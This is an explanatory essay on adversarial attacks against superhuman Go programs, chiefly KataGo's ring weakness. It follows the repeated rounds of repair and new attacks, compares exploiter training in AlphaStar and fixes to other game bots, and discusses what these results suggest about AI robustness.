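Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about whether this counts as a human win. The post's author compared it to ordinary preparation. If a chess player studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and finds a refutation of one of his openings, we still say the player won. A commenter replied that the Go win was a borderline case, because the attacker had queried a copy of its opponent millions of times. The commenter argued that someone who could query a simulated Carlsen that many times would hardly deserve sole credit for beating him.

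The author, still using the chess example, answered that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning variations. A computer can therefore help only by giving the human a general idea to apply to new positions, much as a coach does. Pelrine's results support this. He used the same idea against different programs, with and without extra stones, so he can't have been reciting moves.

The wins prove that a person can use the weakness, but not that a person would have found it. For the worst-case view, the source of the trick doesn't matter, because anyone who reads the paper can try it. The adaptation view gets less support. Although Pelrine learned from a limited number of game records and the frozen bot learned nothing from its losses, a machine had first played about a million games to find the pattern.

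### Why KataGo misjudged rings

Wu's explanation is that KataGo counts the liberties of a ring more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it processes the board in layers that each pass information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network could add each stone's liberties to the total from one neighbour and pass the result to the next. This gives the right answer for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the count can come back to where it started, and the network adds the same liberties again unless it keeps track of what it has already counted. A ring with four liberties might then seem to have eight, as if the opponent needed eight moves to capture it instead of four.

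There is strong evidence that rings are the problem. When Wu edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up but still enclosed the inner group, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity in positions that differed by as little as one stone, which completed or broke the ring but hardly affected the game. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th layer, but those channels showed no unusual difference when the ring was already broken. These channels also changed the most after KataGo trained on ring positions.

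This evidence doesn't directly show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but acknowledged that the details might be wrong. The post's author doubted that the explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, since those problems contain no large ring.

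Wu also argued that KataGo's training did little to reward a better method. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. They are rare enough in professional play to make the news. The simple method works in nearly all games, and a more careful one would take up capacity that the network could use for something else. When KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions, its evaluations of many of them changed dramatically within two months. So the network could learn to judge these positions better, and had mainly lacked training on them.

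Wang asked whether the network's design or the self-play training caused the weakness. One way to test this is to train another kind of network in a similar way. A vision transformer can pass information directly between distant points, so it wouldn't need to relay a count from stone to stone. FAR AI reports that the original attacker, without further training, beat a transformer-based Go program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. This suggests that the convolutional design isn't the only cause. The low win rate doesn't show that the transformer was safer, because the attacker had never trained against it.

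KataGo has another weakness besides rings. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can win simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. People find this easy, but KataGo lost 40% of its games as Black from this position against a copy of itself. The team thinks it fails because the sequence is long and a single missed reply loses the game. The position would hardly ever occur in a real game, so human opponents can't exploit it as they can the ring attack.

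### Why players had not found it themselves

Visitors to a Dota 2 championship discovered creep pulling within about a thousand games, and MaNa found his transport trick during a single game of StarCraft II. Go players had far better opportunities to find KataGo's weakness. They could play KataGo bots as often as they liked for years, and they could download the program and examine its evaluation of any position. Yet nobody seems to have exploited the weakness before the attacker did.

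One likely reason is that a half-finished ring attack looks lost. Creep pulling shows results within minutes, but the Go player has to give up most of the board for a hundred moves or more, and KataGo rates that player as losing until just before the capture. Someone experimenting with strange moves would have no reason to continue. The attacking program overcame this by playing about a million games, starting with weaker opponents. Many people also used KataGo to analyse games and practise, so few may have been trying seriously to beat it.

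After the team published its games, other people soon copied the attack. By contrast, few teams seem to have copied whatever the ten-win team did against OpenAI Five, though nobody had published instructions for that. It is less clear how good at Go a player has to be to use the attack. VICE says that even intermediate players could exploit the blind spot, whereas *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tells readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves. The named example, Pelrine, is an expert.

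Later work has relied mostly on computer attackers. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers could still capture rings from a KataGo that had trained against the attack. Pelrine won again in March 2024, against a retrained version playing without search, according to FAR AI. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original 97% result and presents a less compute-intensive way to find situations that defeat an agent, without training an attacker. It is unclear whether anyone has used the ring attack by hand against a retrained KataGo searching at full strength.

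## Whether a known weakness can be repaired

KataGo's developers stopped the original ring attack by training the program on ring positions. Researchers then trained a new ring attack, which beat the repaired program. Each time this happens, it becomes harder to treat the exploit as a temporary early flaw.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before release by training an agent against opponents designed to find them, as DeepMind did on a large scale with AlphaStar.

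### AlphaStar's exploiters

An agent that trains only against itself can cycle through strategies without making progress. DeepMind compares this to switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, where each choice beats the one before it.

A common remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions. DeepMind found that even this did not produce strong StarCraft agents. The agent dropped strategies that were harder to improve before it had learned to play them well, and then got little practice against them.

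DeepMind's solution resembles the way people practise with friends. A friend who wants to help you improve might play one annoying strategy over and over, without caring whether it would beat anybody else. AlphaStar's league therefore contained agents with different jobs, according to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019):

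- Main agents tried to beat everyone. They trained against themselves and against frozen copies of all the league's past players.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents.
- League exploiters trained against all past players, looking for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

The league had a main agent and a main exploiter for each of the three races, plus six league exploiters. Agents occasionally added frozen copies of themselves to the pool. After doing so, an exploiter could reset to its starting network, which had been trained only to imitate human games. Resetting presumably helped it find a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the one it had already found.

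AlphaStar's main exploiters are much like the program that beat KataGo, since both train against one target and may play badly against other opponents. But AlphaStar's main agents were still learning when the exploiters found their weaknesses, so the agents could practise against each trick before any human saw it.

AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed some weaknesses. MaNa said he could still spot a few in the final version. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters that each pursue a specific goal are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which had no such goals. AlphaStar's league training also seems to need enormous amounts of computing. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy the league that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and trained on them at 1/30 of its rate. The smaller league produced little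 variety of strategy.

### Why varied opponents help

In their spinning-top paper, Czarnecki and colleagues give a mathematical reason for training against many kinds of opponent. Suppose a game has several skill levels. Everyone at level 2 beats everyone at level 1, but each level has its own rock, paper and scissors styles, which beat one another in the usual loop.

If a trainer keeps only the level-1 rock player and trains a new player to beat it, the result may be the level-1 paper player. Repeating this with each new player may produce scissors, then rock again, and the cycle can continue forever without leaving level 1. If the trainer instead keeps all three level-1 players and trains a new player to beat every one of them, any player that succeeds must come from a higher level.

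Czarnecki and colleagues proved a version of this for groups of strategies that counter one another. They also simulated training with strategies sampled from nine real games. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies, but once the population passed a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. There is no simple way to work out the critical size for a game as large as Go or StarCraft.

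"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" suggests that strong agents need less variety in their training opponents, because there are fewer distinct playing styles at the highest levels of skill. An agent that searches ahead, or that starts by imitating people, begins training at a level where it has fewer styles to cover. This would explain why plain self-play worked so well in Go.

A designer who trained KataGo against every style of play near its own level would have left out the ring attacker, which loses to novices. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce an agent that beats its training opponents and is still highly exploitable, and they mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five. To catch such weaknesses, developers have to choose opponents for how well they beat one target, whatever their general strength. Exploiters are opponents of this kind, but KataGo's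 self-play included none.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

KataGo's developers began their repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. The repair worked against the original attacker, whose win rate fell from 97% to zero.

Tom Tseng and several of the researchers behind the original attack tested this repair, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They let the attacker train further against the repaired program, and the results went back and forth:

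1. By May 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for five months. A retrained attacker won 47% of its games against it at 4,096 visits per move.
2. Another attacker won 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.
3. In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from the team's latest attacks to the training games. By May, the attacker that had won 65% was winning only 3%.
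4. The team trained yet another attacker against the May 2024 network. It won 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

Training that last attacker took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 processor), starting from an older attacker that had taken about 3,400. Training KataGo had taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

The repairs had some effect. The December attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and the team suspects that the repair left fewer shapes that worked. The May attacker built a larger, longer ring. It won 56% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits, whereas the original attacker won 72% against the unrepaired KataGo even at ten million visits.

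The team started one attacker from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, hoping it would find a different attack. This attacker found what the team calls the gift attack and won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two of its stones. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that doing so would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that was effectively dead.

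The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as an input, and the exchange would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture had been legal. The ring training probably didn't cause it, because KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions. Training on gift positions cut this attacker's win rate to zero in 200 games. The team does not report training a new gift attacker against the repaired network, so the repair has not been properly tested.

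In May 2024, KataGo's developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks. The team did not test these because it would have had to rework its attack software. No published attack on these networks has turned up, nor has any good evidence that they would resist one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mainly want a strong Go program, so they gave ring positions only a small share of the training. Tseng's team tried a heavier repair. It took the 2022 network and alternated between two steps:

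1. Train KataGo until its win rate against the current attacker levels off. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker, and the rest against itself so that it doesn't forget normal Go.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the attacker until it wins most of its games at some chosen amount of search, or until it has used up its share of computing.

After nine rounds of training against attackers, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to them. The team then trained a ninth attacker against the finished network. This attacker won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 42% when it used 65,536.

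The team also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. They won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, a superhuman setting, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. One passes for its first few moves. The other gets KataGo to build its ring out of "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that are normally safe because the owner can always connect them. At the end, the attacker threatens to split one of these joints. KataGo should capture some of the attacker's stones, but it connects the joint instead and loses the entire ring.

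All these attackers still used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the group inside them. The team's Go expert thought a person who knew how to stop one attacker would almost certainly know how to stop them all. KataGo, however, learned to stop each one without learning what they had in common.

*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) says that new attacks were harder to find than they had been against the undefended program. This seems right for high amounts of search. At 256 visits, though, the bamboo-joint attacker was winning most of its games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker did against the original KataGo.

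The repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker in normal games, where the old version beat the repaired one 66% of the time at 4,096 visits. Few users would notice the difference, because both versions are far stronger than any human.

The compute figures can be read as favouring either developers or attackers. Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks 5,114, about 18 times as much. The team still thinks attackers have the advantage, because an attack takes a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. A developer who can update the program after every attack is in a fairly good position. But if the program stays frozen while people play it, the developer can't respond to a new attack, however little compute a repair would take.

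If attacks took less computation to find, developers could also train their agents against more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* proposes one possible method, a search called MADRID that needs no training and isn't tied to a particular kind of agent. Nobody seems to have used it to repair KataGo.

### A different kind of network

For its remaining defence, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained the new program from scratch through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. The team estimates that the program, at 65,536 visits, is slightly better than the best humans. It won two of three games against professionals.

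The program lost to Ryan Li because of a different kind of weakness, one that can be repaired. Li played the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence in one corner, and the program misplayed it and never caught up. The program won their next game, after Li agreed to avoid the sequence. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed the Flying Dagger, and its developers fixed the problem by adding positions from the sequence to its training. The fix seems to have lasted, perhaps because an opening sequence starts from nearly the same position every time.

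The transformer still had the ring weakness. The original attacker already won a few games against it, and after another 409 GPU-days of training it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker also did well against a small convolutional network that the team had trained for comparison, so it did not depend on a quirk of transformers. The extra training alone used 73% as much compute as training the transformer.

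The result counts against David Wu's idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The team now suspects that self-play causes it. An agent that only plays opponents of its own strength, which judge the board as it does, can learn a flawed way of evaluating groups that its training never exposes.

| Program | Older attackers' win rate | New attacker's win rate | Reported human wins |
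|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% for the original attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | At 512 and 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | None |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few percent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | None |
| Transformer program | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | At 65,536 visits |

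### Whether people could use the new attacks

Kellin Pelrine studied the new attackers' games, as he had the original's, and tried to copy them without computer help, with mixed results.

The gift attack worked for the human player only when KataGo did not search. He could easily get KataGo to offer the gift, but he had to keep its lead small enough for the gift to matter. He tried several times at 256 and 512 visits and failed. The difficulty seems to be that KataGo must rate the local area as worth a move but not search far enough there to find the danger. The attacking program can arrange the rest of the board precisely enough to achieve this, but a person apparently can't.

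Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with the December ring attack against KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have diverted KataGo's search from the threat.

The larger ring was much easier. He beat the December 2023 network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, although the attacker had trained against the May 2024 network. The transformer was the easiest target, even at 65,536 visits.

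A year of repairs had made the exploit less reliable but had not put it out of human reach. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the KGS bot in 2023, while the repaired networks have lost only single games to humans, after varying numbers of failed attempts. Pelrine is also an expert who helped design the attacks. An ordinary strong amateur might find the repaired KataGo unbeatable in practice, which would roughly meet the average-record view's standard for a repair.

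### Repairs to the Dota bot and Libratus

Pajkatt exploited a weakness in OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot by buying a magic wand early. OpenAI fixed the weakness within days by adding the missing item to the bot's training. Professionals continued to play the bot that week, but there is no record of anyone systematically trying variations on Pajkatt's trick. It is also unknown whether anyone retried creep pulling or the other exploits visitors had used.

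Libratus's overnight repairs faced a better test, because the same four professionals came back each morning to look for bet sizes the repairs had missed. After 20 days, the professionals had lost heavily. But nobody trained a program against a frozen copy of Libratus, which might have found weaknesses that people playing by hand did not. KataGo had also looked safe for years until somebody trained a program against a frozen copy of it.

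The weaknesses also differed in how many cases a repair had to cover. A missing item is one entry on a list. A bet size is one number, and a good response to it also works reasonably well for nearby numbers. A ring can be large or small, anywhere on the board, with almost anything inside it, so developers cannot list every case. The network has to learn the general idea from examples, which KataGo has so far failed to do.

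### What a test on the old exploit can show

Developers naturally test a repair by trying the exploit again. Suppose, as an invented example, that an exploit has 20 variants and the repair stops five of them, including the one that everybody knows. The old exploit now fails every time. It would also fail every time if the repair had stopped all 20, so the test cannot tell the two cases apart. An attacker who picks two different variants at random will find at least one that works with probability

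$$1 - \frac{5}{20} \times \frac{4}{19} \approx 0.95.$$

KataGo's May 2024 network was almost completely safe against the older attacks, but a new attacker beat it three times out of four. FAR AI reports that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy", so withstanding one is a low bar.

Some attackers can also beat programs they never trained against. The ninth attacker from the team's experiment won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo and the team's program had been repaired separately, but apparently still shared some weaknesses.

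A new attacker's failure is weak evidence that a weakness has been repaired. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their targets when the targets used 16 or more visits. If the experiment had stopped there, the repair might have seemed successful. The ninth attacker then beat all the earlier versions of the target, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. An attacker's progress in training is also hard to predict. The original ring attacker made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

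Tseng's team therefore suggests measuring how much it costs to beat a program. For a program $\pi$ with a fixed amount of search per move, one version of the measure is

$$R(\pi) = \min\{\text{cost of training } a : a \text{ wins at least half its games against } \pi\},$$

where the attacker $a$ may not use more computing per move than $\pi$ does. The result can't be higher than the cost of training $\pi$ itself, since a copy of $\pi$ would win half the games. Nobody can try every possible attacker, so any successful attack gives only an upper limit.

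At 4,096 visits, the upper limit on the compute needed to train an attack against the original KataGo is about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. (Wang and colleagues gave 14% because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.) The limit for the May 2024 network is about 9%, so on this measure more than a year of training on ring positions made no visible difference. The nine-round network does better, at 26%. These figures are upper limits, so a cleverer attacker could change the order.

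The team also proposes a standard based on human play. A program fails it if a player of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could reliably save a game the program would lose. This standard is much less demanding than perfect play, but none of the repaired programs meets it. An amateur can stop the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger.

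### Whether the lesson extends beyond games

Tseng's team argues that Go should be one of the easier places to make an AI system robust, because KataGo is far stronger than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. In principle, a program in a zero-sum game can also become harder to exploit without playing worse. The ring attack is consistent enough that a novice can learn to stop it. If simple repairs fail even here, the team expects robustness to be harder still to achieve in open-ended, real-world uses.

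The difficulty of repairing KataGo may come from how Go programs learn, which is the best reason to doubt that other game agents are as hard to repair. If self-play caused KataGo's weakness, the failed repairs are evidence mostly about programs trained that way. Other methods can do better, as in poker, where Cepheus was trained directly toward an equilibrium strategy and ended up with almost no weaknesses. The team that attempted the repairs mentions such methods, and populations of agents like AlphaStar's, as promising alternatives that it did not test in Go.

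The Go researchers can fairly reply that image classifiers and language models also fail badly under attack, even though they don't learn mainly through self-play. But the argument then rests on failures that were already known and that the Go experiments do little to explain. The experiments add a clear case in which a system was much better than humans on average but still not robust, and a few sensible repairs were not enough to fix it. Cepheus also offers less reassurance outside games, because an equilibrium strategy requires fixed rules and an agreed measure of winning.

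Attackers in Go also have advantages that they may not have elsewhere. They can play against a frozen copy of the agent as often as they like, and it does not detect that the same opponent keeps trying strange things. The operator of a real service could watch for this and update the system during an attack. The team suggests such defences for future work.

Larger networks might be more robust, but the Go experiments give little reason to expect it. The team trained its transformer in three sizes, switching to a larger network each time progress slowed. The ring weakness shrank briefly after each switch, because the new network started with random parameters, but it soon returned. In general, the stronger the program became, the more often it lost to the original ring attacker. The largest of these networks had only about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these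 results are poor evidence about much bigger models. A natural next step would be to test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in 2024.
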